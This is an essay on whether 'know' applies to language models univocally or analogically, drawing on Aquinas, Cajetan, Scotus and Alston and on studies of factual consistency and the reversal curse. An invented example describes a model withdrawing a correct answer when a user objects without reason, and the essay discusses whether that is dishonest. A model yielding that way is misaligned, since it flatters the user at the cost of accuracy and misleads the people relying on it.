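# Do Language Models "Know" in the Same Sense as People? Univocal and Analogical Attributions of Knowledge

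## What is being asked when we ask whether a language model knows something?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and the models behind chat systems are trained further to answer questions. People routinely say that such models know things. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether "know" means the same thing here as it does when said of a person. The disagreement is sharper because the same model may state a fact correctly when a prompt is worded one way and get it wrong when it is worded another way.

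In the ten-question example, an invented case, someone asks a model ten times where a certain composer was born. Seven answers name the right town, and the other three each name a different wrong one. One wrong answer follows a rewording of the question. Another follows a reversed question, "Which composer was born in...?", with the right town filled in. The model names a different composer and says the original one was born elsewhere. The third comes after a user objects to the correct answer without giving a reason, and the model withdraws it and names a new town.

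A teacher who heard these answers from a pupil might suspect that the pupil half remembered the lesson or wanted to please. It is less clear that either explanation makes sense for a model, partly because of how a model produces an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

A neural network consists of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to continue text from a corpus that often contains trillions of words. In post-training, its developers train it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its replies. Whatever the network retains about the composer, such as his birthplace, is a by-product of these adjustments rather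 than an entry someone wrote in a table. The weights stay the same through all ten questions.

The context changes. It is everything the model receives before it answers, including the wording of the question, the language, earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions. The network takes the context as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, adds it to the string and runs the network again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, compare the picking to a weighted lottery. If the question is who directed *Fight Club*, the first draw may produce "David" and the next "Fincher".

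The same weights can therefore give different answers for two reasons. A different context changes the probabilities, even when the fact is the same. Even in the same context, random sampling can produce different answers. Suppose the plain question gives the right town a probability of 0.9, and treat the town's name as a single draw. If the question is asked ten times in identical words, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

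Operators can turn off random sampling by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token. Commercial services still return varying answers at that setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces the variation to the way computers add. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

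This makes the ten-question example weaker evidence than it looks, because each awkward context occurs only once. The wrong answer after the rewording may mean that the rewording shifted the probabilities, or it may be a chance result that could also have occurred with the plain wording. To tell which, a tester would have to ask the question many times in each wording and compare the proportions of wrong answers.

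### Belief and knowledge in people

Philosophers generally use "belief" to mean the attitude of regarding something as true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the examples of believing that 2 + 2 = 4 and believing that God exists. The term implies neither doubt nor reflection, and people aren't thinking about most of what they believe at any given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) distinguishes two broad accounts of this attitude. Representationalists hold that a believer has the information stored in a form that can guide inference and action. Dispositionalists hold that belief consists in tendencies to assent to the claim, show surprise if it turns out false, and rely on it in making plans. In people, the stored information and these tendencies mostly occur together. In the ten-question example they might not, since the weights could store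 the right town while the answers remain inconsistent.

Knowledge also requires truth. "Know" is factive: nobody can know a falsehood, so the three wrong answers cannot express knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) cites a dissenter, Allan Hazlett, who points out that people will say spectators "knew" the home team would lose even when it came back and won. Most epistemologists treat such remarks as exaggeration. True belief is not enough for knowledge either. If William believes for no reason that a tossed coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true by luck and he did not know it. The traditional analysis therefore adds justification, which is roughly adequate support from evidence. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that even justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, and no fuller analysis has won general agreement.

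In everyday talk, people sometimes apply "know" by a looser standard. If asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, to use John Hawthorne's example, we would naturally count everyone who answers "Vienna", whatever their grounds. Some philosophers infer that "know" has a lightweight sense that requires only true belief, while others consider the reply loose talk. If the lightweight sense exists, someone who says that a model knows the birthplace "in a weaker sense" may mean a sense that people already apply to each other. We would then need no special sense for models, but the model would still need to have a belief.

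### Meaning, existence and evidence

"Does the model know?" conflates three questions: what "knows" means when someone says it of a model, whether the model has the state that "knows" refers to in that sense, and how anyone could tell.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy* sets out three terms from medieval logic that are useful for the question of meaning. A word is univocal when it applies to two things in the same sense, as "animal" does to people and oxen. It is equivocal when the senses are unrelated, as with the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. It is analogical when the senses differ but are systematically related, as when we call a dog healthy and also call its food healthy because the food contributes to the dog's health.

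In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) uses two short conversations to ask what "knew" means. Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She asks BOT, a fictional system built on a language model, the same question and gets the same answer. She might fairly say that both of them knew, but Shanahan thinks the word has a different sense in each case. Bob understands that Alice wants to find something out, and he can check his answer against a book, another person or the world, whereas the model inside BOT computes likely continuations of a text. Shanahan thinks that saying the bare model "knew" about Burundi would be a figure of speech, as it would be for Wikipedia. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, though for something as simple as BOT he answers no.

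Shanahan was writing about the question-answering systems of 2022, and he allowed that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that could test its statements and correct itself. The argument about the bare model also has a gap. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that prediction is all a model does from the fact that its training rewarded prediction. We have to study a trained network to find out what it computes. Shanahan's contrast between Bob and BOT still gives a reason to doubt that "know" is univocal, but that reason depends more on what each can do with the answer than on the training objective.

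Keeling and Street show that the questions of meaning, existence and evidence can have quite different answers. They discuss credence, a degree of confidence in a claim. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, and that models may plausibly have such states, although the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that the usual ways of measuring credences may be unreliable even if models have them. One way is to ask a question repeatedly and count the answers. If 95 answers in 100 name Fincher, the method assigns the model about 95 per cent confidence that he directed the film. Counted the same way, the ten-question example gives 70 per cent confidence in the right town. But changing the temperature alters the spread of answers without changing the model's weights, so the figure may reflect the setting as much as the model. The ten contexts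 also differ, so they are not ten trials of one question. These problems with the measurement leave open whether the model has any confidence to measure.

A common argument leaves out these distinctions. It concludes from a model's inconsistent answers that "knows" must have a different sense when people say it of models. But those answers also fit at least two other conclusions: that the word keeps its ordinary sense and the model lacks knowledge, or that the model has knowledge that some contexts prevent it from showing. To support a conclusion about meaning, the argument needs a further premise about what the ordinary sense requires.

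### Not knowing, and knowing in another sense

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, presents two views. Yildirim and Paul credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, without the grounded concepts of human understanding. Other cognitive scientists, including Goddu and colleagues, respond that models do not know anything in the human sense. Taken literally, this response does not contradict Yildirim and Paul, who also deny that models have knowledge in the human sense. The two sides disagree only if the critics also mean that the instrumental state should not be called knowledge.

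The two verdicts commit their defenders to different things. Someone who says that the model does not know is using the word in its ordinary sense and claiming that the model falls short. Someone who says that it knows in another sense must explain that sense, including what would count as a model's failing to know. Suppose that the same model, asked ten times about a more obscure composer, names ten different towns, one of them correct. On the first view, the model knows neither composer's birthplace. A defender of the second view can say that it knows the first birthplace and not the second, but then has to explain where the line falls and why. If every correct output counted as knowledge in the new sense, the one lucky answer would count too, and the claim that the model knows would add nothing to a record of right and wrong answers.

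Even people willing to say that language models know things disagree about when a model counts as knowing something. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The paper asks whether a model must get every paraphrase right to know the fact, and answers that this depends on the definition of knowledge. But people can disagree about how strict the definition should be and still use "know" in the same sense, just as two people can mean the same thing by "tall" and disagree about who is tall.

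### What carries over from people to models

"Know" is one of the ten most common verbs in English, and Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of* says it allegedly has an equivalent in every human language. The word is so familiar that we don't notice the expectations it carries. If a person knows where a composer was born, we expect the same answer tomorrow, when the wording changes, and when someone raises a baseless objection. Saying that a model knows something in the ordinary sense invites the same expectations, and the model in the ten-question example fails to meet them. If "know" is used in an analogical sense, we have to work out which of these expectations still apply.

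We can ask whether a model is reliable without using the word "know." *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking which tasks a model performs reliably instead of whether it has a mind. For example, a user who wants birthplaces can test the model on birthplaces, with each question worded several ways, and use the score to decide whether to rely on its answers.

Honesty is harder to handle that way. To lie is, roughly, to assert something you believe is false. When the model drops the right town because a user objects, it is dishonest only if it still believes its first answer. If it had no belief, the new answer is neither a lie nor an honest mistake, and "training a model to be honest" can only mean making its statements accurate and its expressions of confidence well calibrated, so that claims it marks as 80 per cent likely are true 80 per cent of the time.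 Researchers want more than this. Keeling and Street cite several who observe that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a person who is. That worry makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own, which it could report correctly or incorrectly.

Responsibility raises a similar difficulty. A witness who knows the truth but says something else is responsible for doing so, and people who take the witness's word are relying on testimony. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that models testify, arguing that their outputs assert nothing, just as an ant asserts nothing when its trail in the sand happens to look like a sentence. The paper grants that people gain knowledge by using models, and considers what they are relying on when they do. They might rely on a model's record of accuracy, as they do with a thermometer. In that case,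 blame for an error falls on the maker or on the person who trusted the instrument too much.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes to judge a model's outputs as knowledge claims, whatever goes on inside the model. On this view, a system that announces "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, whether or not it believed anything. The same standard applies to the composer's birthplace. It identifies a fault in the answer but does not settle who is responsible for it. With a person, that would normally be the speaker.

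## What do univocal, equivocal and analogical mean?

### Aristotle on shared names

In *Categories*, Aristotle sorts things that share a name by whether they also share its definition. He calls a man and an ox synonymous because the name "animal" applies to both with the same definition. He calls a man and a picture homonymous because the name applies to both with different definitions. Latin writers used "univocal" for synonymous and "equivocal" for homonymous, and applied the terms to words as well as to things.

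The picture looks odd as an example because the Greek word Aristotle used meant both "animal" and "image". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on medieval analogy, medieval logicians did not know this. They thought the painted man is called an animal because his outline resembles a living man's.

Alston's *Aquinas on Theological Predication* points out that "univocal" describes how two or more uses of a word compare. We therefore can't say whether "animal" is univocal without specifying which uses we have in mind.

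The senses of an equivocal word can be more or less closely related. Boethius, who passed Greek logic on to the Latin world, separated chance equivocals from deliberate ones. He treated the Latin word *canis*, which applied to a barking dog, a sea creature and a constellation, as a chance equivocal. "Healthy" is a deliberate equivocal when applied to a dog, its food and its urine, which is healthy only as a sign of the dog's health. We have to mention an animal's health to explain what "healthy" means when applied to food or urine, but we can explain an animal's health without mentioning either. Aristotle discusses this pattern in the *Metaphysics*, where he argues that "being" also has many senses related to one central sense.

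Aristotle did not use the Greek word *analogia* for this pattern, but for a likeness between two relations: A is to B as C is to D. In his example, a cuttlefish's inner shell, a fish's spine and an animal's bone have no common name, although each does roughly the same thing for its owner. Hochschild (2019), in *Aquinas's Two Concepts of Analogy*, therefore separates two ideas that later writers conflated. "Associated meaning" is a relation between senses of a word, as with "healthy". "Proportional likeness" is a relation between things, such as the likeness between a map and the land it shows. Either can occur without the other. Food and urine are both called "healthy" although they are not alike, and a spine is to a fish as the inner shell is to a cuttlefish even if we have no one word for both. By the thirteenth century the Latin *analogia* covered both ideas, and many later disputes about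 analogy come from this double use.

### Aquinas on words used of God

Theologians needed an account of such words because people learn what "good" and "wise" mean by applying them to one another, and then apply them to God. Aquinas devotes question 13 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae* to what these words mean when applied to God.

Aquinas first sets metaphors aside. A rock is material by definition, so God can be a rock only metaphorically. The meanings of "good", "wise" and "living" do not include a creature's limits, and he thinks these words apply to God literally. He then asks whether they have the same sense when people apply them to creatures.

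His reasons for answering no depend, as Alston shows, on the doctrine that God is simple. A simple being has no parts of any kind, and it is identical to each of its properties, which are therefore identical to one another. When we call Peter wise, we describe one of his several features. He could be wise without being powerful, and he could lose his wisdom and still be Peter. Neither could be true of a simple being. Dvořák (2021), in *Metaphysical Principles at the Basis of Analogical Predication of God and Creatures*, explains that for Aquinas "God is wise" is equivalent to "God is wisdom", whereas "Peter is wise" does not imply that Peter is wisdom. God is also justice, so wisdom and justice are the same thing in God, though not in people. Dvořák concludes that the wisdom in God and the wisdom in Peter are two different properties, related roughly as a sitter's features are to those in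 an imperfect portrait.

Someone who does not believe that God is simple has little reason to accept this argument. Alston remarks that twentieth-century philosophers who deny univocity more often appeal to God's being immaterial or outside time. Aquinas did not regard immateriality as an obstacle to univocity.

Aquinas also denies that the words are purely equivocal. If "wise" had unrelated meanings when said of God and of Peter, as "bank" does when said of a river's edge and of a lender, no argument from facts about creatures could reach a conclusion about God. Aquinas thinks that everything people can know about God without revelation rests on such arguments. He also holds that effects resemble their causes, so creatures must resemble the God who made them. Having rejected both other options, he concludes that the words are used analogically.

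Aquinas considers the objection that every equivocal use of a word depends on a univocal one. On this view, we can call a dogfish a "dog" in a second sense only because "dog" already applies in one sense to all barking dogs. If no word applied univocally, explanations of meaning would never end. Aquinas replies that univocal uses depend on "being", which applies analogically to everything there is. He therefore does not accept that an analogical use must always rest on a univocal one.

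Question 13 also distinguishes the perfection a word signifies from the manner in which the word signifies it. In "God is good", the perfection is goodness, and the manner comes from the grammar. Joining an adjective to a subject with a present-tense verb suggests that the subject has a property, could lack it, and has it at a certain time. None of this fits a simple and eternal being, so people who speak carefully about God have to discount it. Clarke (1976), in *Analogy and the Meaningfulness of Language about God*, adds that these suggestions are not part of the claim even when the subject is a person. For example, "John is wise and powerful" does not specify how his wisdom and power are connected.

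This defence seems to make the word univocal. If the manner of signifying is no part of what we assert, then all we assert of God and of John is the perfection, and we seem to assert the same thing of both. Aquinas thinks that God's goodness is unlike ours even after we discount the grammar, but "good" can have one sense even if two things are good in very different ways.

Words applied to God also differ from "healthy" in which use is primary. We first call animals healthy, and health really belongs to them. Aquinas thinks we likewise take the meaning of "good" from creatures, but that goodness belongs first to God, who causes it in everything else.

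### Cajetan's kinds of analogy

Aquinas used analogy to solve particular problems but never set out a theory of it. Cardinal Cajetan (Thomas de Vio) supplied one in 1498 in *De nominum analogia* ("On the Analogy of Names"), which distinguished three kinds of analogy. In the first, analogy of inequality, a word such as "body" has one definition for everything it covers, although some of those things are more perfect than others. Logicians count such words as univocal, so Cajetan considered "analogy" a misnomer here.

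In analogy of attribution, a word belongs properly to one thing, and we apply it to others because they are related to that thing. "Healthy" is the standard example. Alston offers "academic", which applies first to activities such as teaching and learning. An academic salary pays for those activities and an academic building houses them, but neither resembles teaching. Using a word this way conveys how one thing is connected with another, but not necessarily what either is like in itself.

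Analogy of proportionality depends on a likeness between relations. In Aquinas's arithmetic example, six and four are alike because six is twice three and four is twice two. He also compares sight with understanding, because sight is in the eye as understanding is in the mind. So we can say that someone sees a tree and that she sees why a proof works. Alston's example is "act". A person is related to what she does somewhat as a stone is related to its reaction when pushed, so we can say that both act.

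Metaphors also depend on likenesses of this kind. Medieval writers said that a flowering meadow smiles, because flowers make a meadow beautiful as a smile does a face. Cajetan therefore divided proportionality into proper, where what the word signifies is really present in both things, and metaphorical, where it is present in only one. For example, Christians call Christ a lion because he acted bravely, although he does not have a lion's nature.

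A word used as a metaphor can gain a wider literal sense as usage changes. In an early work, Aquinas considers whether "light" applies literally to spiritual things. If the word means what makes bodies visible to the eye, then "the light of reason" is a metaphor. If people have come to use it for whatever makes something manifest, then reason is literally a light. Reason may even be a better example of light than the sun, since what the intellect grasps is more fully manifest.

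The American philosopher Ralph McInerny used this kind of case against Cajetan. Both "God is a lion" and "God is wise" rest on a likeness between relations, so that likeness cannot be what makes "wise" analogical. In McInerny's view, an analogical word differs from a metaphor because it has acquired an extended meaning that really covers the new case while still referring back to the original one. He also accused Cajetan of misreading his main source, Aquinas's commentary on the *Sentences* (the standard theology textbook of the time). Aquinas distinguishes cases like "healthy", cases like "body", and cases like "being", "truth" and "goodness", and Cajetan took the last group to be examples of proportionality.

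Scholars still disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lawrence Dewan accused McInerny of leaving out words that support Cajetan's reading. Hochschild has argued that Aquinas never changed his mind, but appealed to attribution when discussing what God causes and to proportionality when discussing the form that a likeness takes. McInerny's point about metaphor does not depend on who is right about the text. Anyone who shows that A is to B as C is to D still has to show that the word's meaning covers both A and C, because the comparison alone would support a metaphor just as well.

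### Scotus's two tests

John Duns Scotus, a theologian born in 1266, thought that some words apply to God and creatures in exactly the same sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus*, this is his main difference from Aquinas on the subject, since both deny that people can know God's essence in this life. To avoid a quarrel over terms, Scotus defined a univocal concept in his *Ordinatio* as one with enough unity to pass two tests, in a passage that *Scotus, Aquinas, & Radical Orthodoxy* quotes.

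The first concerns contradiction. If one person affirms a concept of something and another denies it of the same thing, they must contradict each other. "This ox is an animal" and "This ox is not an animal" cannot both be true. But suppose two people are looking at the grassy slope beside a river. One says "That is a bank", and the other, who wants to deposit money, says "That is not a bank". Both are right, so "bank" expresses two concepts.

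The second test concerns syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises with a term in common. The shared term, called the middle term, appears in both premises and drops out of the conclusion:

- Every animal is mortal.
- Every ox is an animal.
- Therefore every ox is mortal.

The argument is valid because "animal" means the same in both premises. Compare this one, which medieval students met in a logic textbook by Peter of Spain:

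- Everything healthy is an animal.
- This urine is healthy.
- Therefore this urine is an animal.

The first premise is true if "healthy" means having health, and the second if it means being a sign of health. No single sense makes both true, so the conclusion does not follow. "Healthy" also fails the first test. One person can truly say that the urine is healthy, meaning that it is a sign of health, while another truly says that it is not, meaning that it has no health of its own.

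Neither test requires things that fall under one concept to be alike in their make-up. The common doctrine before Scotus was that a univocal term had to pick out a natural kind or something else in Aristotle's categories. Scotus dropped that requirement, which allowed him to hold both that one concept of being covers God and creatures and that they have no real component in common. His followers found the two claims hard to reconcile. Some concluded that God and creatures must have something real in common, and others that the shared concept exists only in logic.

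Scotus argued that substances and accidents share a single concept of being. Someone may be certain that a thing exists but unsure whether it is a substance, such as a dog, or an accident, such as a dog's colour. She must then have a concept of being that is neither the concept of a substance nor that of an accident. In the same way, someone who hears a rustle in a hedge may be certain that an animal is there but unsure whether it is a fox or a badger. Followers of Aquinas took the argument seriously, but they saw no nature that substances and accidents have in common, and thought it wrong to call "being" univocal without one. Scotus himself had earlier held that "being" was equivocal by chance, and he knew how disruptive his new view would be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scotus* quotes his remark that it threatened to "destroy all philosophy", by which he meant Aristotle's.

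### Does analogy need a univocal core?

Kai Nielsen, a modern critic of the doctrine, revived Scotus's objection in an article published with Clarke's reply in 1976. He took one of Aquinas's descriptions of knowing, on which to know something other than oneself is to possess its form, as the form of another thing, "according to one's natural mode of possession". A "form" here is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and the quoted phrase allows different knowers to possess forms in different ways. Nielsen argued that the rest of the description is the same in all cases of knowing, so we could make up a word for just that part and apply it univocally to every knower.

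He argues that if the uses of an analogical word have something in common, a univocal word could express it, and if they have nothing in common, the word is equivocal. In the seventeenth century the Scotist Bartolomeo Mastri had likewise held that, as far as logic is concerned, every analogy reduces to either univocity or equivocity. Richard Cross has recently read Scotus himself in a similar way.

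The dilemma does little to undermine analogy of attribution. "Healthy" can apply to both food and urine even if they have nothing in common beyond being related to an animal's health. "Health" keeps one sense when we define healthy food as a cause of health and healthy urine as a sign of it, so the explanation has a univocal element, but defenders of attribution have no reason to deny that. The dilemma instead threatens analogy of proportionality, where applying the same word to two things is supposed to indicate that they are alike.

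In Aquinas's arithmetical example, six is to three as four is to two because six is double three and four is double two. "Double" means the same both times, so the analogy has a univocal core. A defender of proportionality can reply that the relations need only be similar, not identical, but then we have to ask what makes them similar, and we face the same dilemma again. In God's case even the similarity is doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars think that Aquinas abandoned proportionality for this reason, since the problem arose in the first place because God is related to his properties so differently from the way we are related to ours.

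Clarke accepts that analogical uses have a common core of meaning but denies that the core is univocal. He thinks the similarity itself varies from case to case, so nobody can separate it from the differences and state it on its own. His examples are an oyster that senses its surroundings by touch, a dog that combines sights and sounds, a person who understands relativity theory, and a mystic who is aware of God. All of them know something, but Clarke thinks we could not say what they have in common without giving examples. Nielsen's formula does not help, because the meaning of "possession" varies as much as that of "knowing". A dog possesses a typewriter's form by having an image of its shape, and a person does so by understanding how it works. Neither possesses it as one possesses a marble in a pocket. Clarke concludes that we grasp the meaning by going through a range of cases and seeing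 how they are alike.

This is a good reply to the claim that Nielsen has already found the core, but it does not show that there is no core. People who understand "red" usually learned it from examples and cannot define it without them, yet the word has the same sense whether we apply it to a brick or a tomato. If we cannot put a similarity into words, that may be only because the concept is hard to analyse.

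Clarke's second point is that we should look at how people use concepts in judgements, not at concepts on their own. The concept of intelligence leaves open how a being is intelligent, and when we judge that a particular being is intelligent, we fill in as much as we know. In his example, we can wonder whether intelligent beings on other planets will signal to us even if we have no idea how their minds work. But a univocal concept can be just as open. "Animal" does not specify how many legs something has, and when we judge that a spider is an animal, we know it has eight.

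Clarke also makes concessions that bring him close to Scotus. He says that an analogical term has enough unity to "function logically quite like a univocal term", and that "intelligence" has no gap in meaning between God and people, only a gap in how each is intelligent. Such a term would pass both of Scotus's tests, which is all Scotus meant by univocity. Clarke maintains that the dispute is more than verbal because his opponents, unlike him, treat meanings as fixed units. Yet he and Scotus seem to agree that a single meaning can cover God and people.

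Clarke says that a theory of analogy can explain how a word might apply beyond the cases from which we learned it, but cannot show that anything exists for the word to describe, or that what exists resembles the familiar cases. To show both in God's case, he relies on a separate argument that the world must have an infinite cause, and he admits that discussing the analogy would be pointless without it.

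### Valid arguments with analogical terms

Cajetan answered Scotus differently. He accepted that the middle term of a syllogism must have a certain unity, but thought an identical proportion supplies it. Whatever is true of one thing because of the proportion is true of the other in a corresponding way. He could claim support from Aristotle, who requires only that a middle term not be equivocal and allows some proofs by analogy.

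Li Vecchi (2010), in *Analogical Deduction via a Calculus of Predicables*, tries to prove Cajetan right with symbolic logic. His example is an argument about Tiresias, the seer of Greek myth: if Tiresias is clear-sighted, he has true beliefs; he is clear-sighted; therefore he has true beliefs. If "clear-sighted" refers to the eyes in the first premise and to the mind in the second, then in ordinary logic these are two predicates, and the argument fails. Li Vecchi points out that both are kinds of perception, and he represents each as a proportion between the perception and the organ that carries it out. Perfect vision makes full use of the eye and perfect understanding makes full use of the mind, so both proportions are 1/1.

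He then restates the argument in two ways. In one, he leaves out the eye and the mind and speaks only of full perception of some unspecified kind:

- If Tiresias has full perception of some kind, he has true belief of some kind.
- He has full perception of some kind.
- Therefore he has true belief of some kind.

This argument is valid by *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A. But "full perception of some kind" has the same sense in both premises. The argument works because Li Vecchi has replaced the analogical term with a univocal one, as Scotus would have advised.

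The other version keeps the difference:

- If Tiresias has full vision with his eyes, he has beliefs based on full vision.
- He has full understanding with his mind.
- Therefore he has beliefs based on full understanding.

Here *modus ponens* does not apply, because the second premise does not state the condition in the first. Li Vecchi introduces a new rule, *modus ponens analogice*, which permits the inference because the proportions match. He says we should judge it, like the ordinary rule, by whether we can see immediately that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

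The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. In standard logic, which Li Vecchi uses, an "if... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Tiresias was blind, so the first premise is true of him whatever his beliefs are based on. If he understands everything but has no beliefs based on his understanding, the second premise is also true and the conclusion is false. To repair the argument, we would have to add that every kind of full perception produces beliefs of the corresponding kind. The conclusion then follows by ordinary logic, and "full perception" again has a single sense.

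Li Vecchi also departs from Cajetan by putting the two kinds of clear sight in a common genus. Cajetan had denied that analogical terms need one, partly because God belongs to no genus. Li Vecchi answers that his genus contains the predicates, not the beings they describe. Even so, his formal treatment supports a more modest conclusion than Cajetan's. People can reason validly with analogical terms when they can state the relation the cases share, and a concept of that relation is univocal by Scotus's tests.

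### Alston's functional concepts

Alston raises the same possibility for everyday analogies. When we say that both people and stones act, we may be able to find a word for exactly what the two cases have in common. "Act" would still be analogical, but we could state how people and stones are alike instead of speaking vaguely of similarity. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas deny that this is always possible. Their favourite counterexample is "being", for which they find no neutral sense that applies equally to a dog and its colour. Alston describes that claim as highly controversial.

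In *Functionalism and Theological Language* (1985), Alston proposed that many psychological words have a common meaning of this kind. A functional concept identifies a thing by what it does and leaves open what it is made of. For example, a clock keeps time, and "clock" means the same whether it uses a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind think that concepts such as belief and intention work in a similar way. On this view, a belief is roughly a state that guides action in light of what someone wants and combines with other beliefs to produce new ones. Alston argued that because the concept doesn't specify what sort of thing plays this role, it could apply in the same sense to God and to human beings, even if God's inner nature is utterly unlike ours.

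Clarke also noticed that words for activities extend to new cases more easily than words for structures, because very different agents can do the same kind of thing. He concluded that such words are analogical, since he thought nobody could state what the activities have in common. If Alston is right, we can state it by describing their function, and the resulting concept passes Scotus's tests.

Alston's proposal fits badly with the doctrine of God's simplicity, which led Aquinas to deny univocity. A function of this kind connects what someone believes, what she wants, and what she does as a result, but a simple being has no distinct states to connect. Anyone who uses Alston's account must either give up God's simplicity or explain how one undivided state can perform the functions of several.

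Which things have beliefs also depends on how much we include in the function of belief. If belief requires only registering a fact about one's surroundings and adjusting to it, then a plant that flowers when the days grow longer has beliefs. Requiring surprise, hesitation and the effort to remember as well would mean that an all-knowing God has no beliefs.

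## How consistent are language models about facts?

### Agreement and accuracy

Factual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer about a fact when only the context changes. Testers measure consistency by comparing a model's answers with one another, and accuracy by comparing them with the truth. In the ten-question example, the model names the right town seven times, so its accuracy is 7/10. Ten answers form (10 × 9)/2 = 45 pairs. The seven right answers give (7 × 6)/2 = 21 agreeing pairs, and the three wrong answers give none because they all name different towns. Pairwise agreement is therefore 21/45, or 47 per cent. If the three wrong answers had named the same town, they would have added three agreeing pairs and raised agreement to 24/45, or 53 per cent, without changing accuracy.

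A model that always names the same wrong town has zero accuracy but perfect agreement between its answers. The two measures can differ less when accuracy is high. If 95 per cent of the answers to a question are right, both answers in a pair will be right, and therefore agree, about 90 per cent of the time (0.95²). So when models get better at a set of facts, their consistency on those facts also rises as a matter of arithmetic.

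Random sampling also lowers agreement. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten and its wrong answers are spread over many towns, two answers to the same question agree about 81 per cent of the time (0.9²). So 81 per cent agreement between two wordings would not be evidence that the rewording mattered.

Agreement is an attractive sign of truth because measuring it requires no list of right answers. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes agreement across contexts as a measure of a model's credibility. The link with truth was weak in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) reports a correlation between consistency and accuracy of 0.32 on multiple-choice questions and 0.42 on long-answer questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

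*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) scores consistency separately for right and wrong answers, and counts it as a merit only for right ones. By that standard, the model in the ten-question example does better if it gives three different wrong answers than if it repeats the same one, although pairwise agreement scores the repeated error higher. When the wrong answers differ, a user who asks twice gets some warning that the model may be wrong.

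### One question, twenty answers

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) kept the context fixed and asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's recent Fable, 175 questions, collecting 20 answers to each. They chose short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously preferable answer, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference would easily explain a contradiction. Another language model then grouped the answers to each question into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together.

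Their measure is entropy, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers that express position k. Entropy is zero when all the answers express the same position, and it grows as they spread out. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions. In the ten-question example, the shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94, or about 2.6 effective positions. The OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 0.06, or 1.06 effective positions. A model would average about 0.06 if one of its twenty answers differed from the rest on three questions out of ten, and all twenty agreed on the other seven. Depending on the model, all twenty answers expressed the same position on between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions.

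Many of the questions draw on AI safety evaluations rather than tests of factual knowledge, and a model that always refuses to answer counts as perfectly coherent. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions. It flagged few, but they do not claim to have shown that these models are coherent.

### Wording and direction

Early research on rewording tested models that filled gaps in sentences. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a test built from 328 English sentence patterns covering 38 relations. The test inserts a name into several patterns that express the same relation and checks whether the model fills the gap with the same word each time. Elazar and colleagues called the consistency of every model they tested poor, though it varied widely between relations. *The Effect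 of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) revised the test and found that larger models were more consistent, but that giving a model retrieved passages helped more than making it larger.

Current models do much better at staying consistent when the framing of a question changes. Graham and colleagues asked 20 short factual questions, each in three ways, for example neutrally, with a promised reward, and with a threatened punishment. The OpenAI and Anthropic models again scored extremely well. This test is narrower than ParaRel, because adding a threat doesn't change the question's wording.

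Rewording a question can also change its meaning. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) gives "was born in" and "is originally from" as two patterns for one relation. But someone born in Lyon who moved to Paris at one month old might well say that she is originally from Paris. A model that completed the first pattern with Lyon and the second with Paris would be right both times, but the test would count its answers as inconsistent.

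One of the wrong answers in the ten-question example was to a reversed question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered 79 per cent of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 per cent of questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Fame could explain some of the gap, since far more text is about Cruise than about his mother. To rule that out, they trained models further on invented facts, such as that a man called Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models learned the facts in the order the training sentences gave them, but could not answer when asked who composed the piece. Models could easily reverse a statement that was in the context, so the difficulty lies in what they retain from training.

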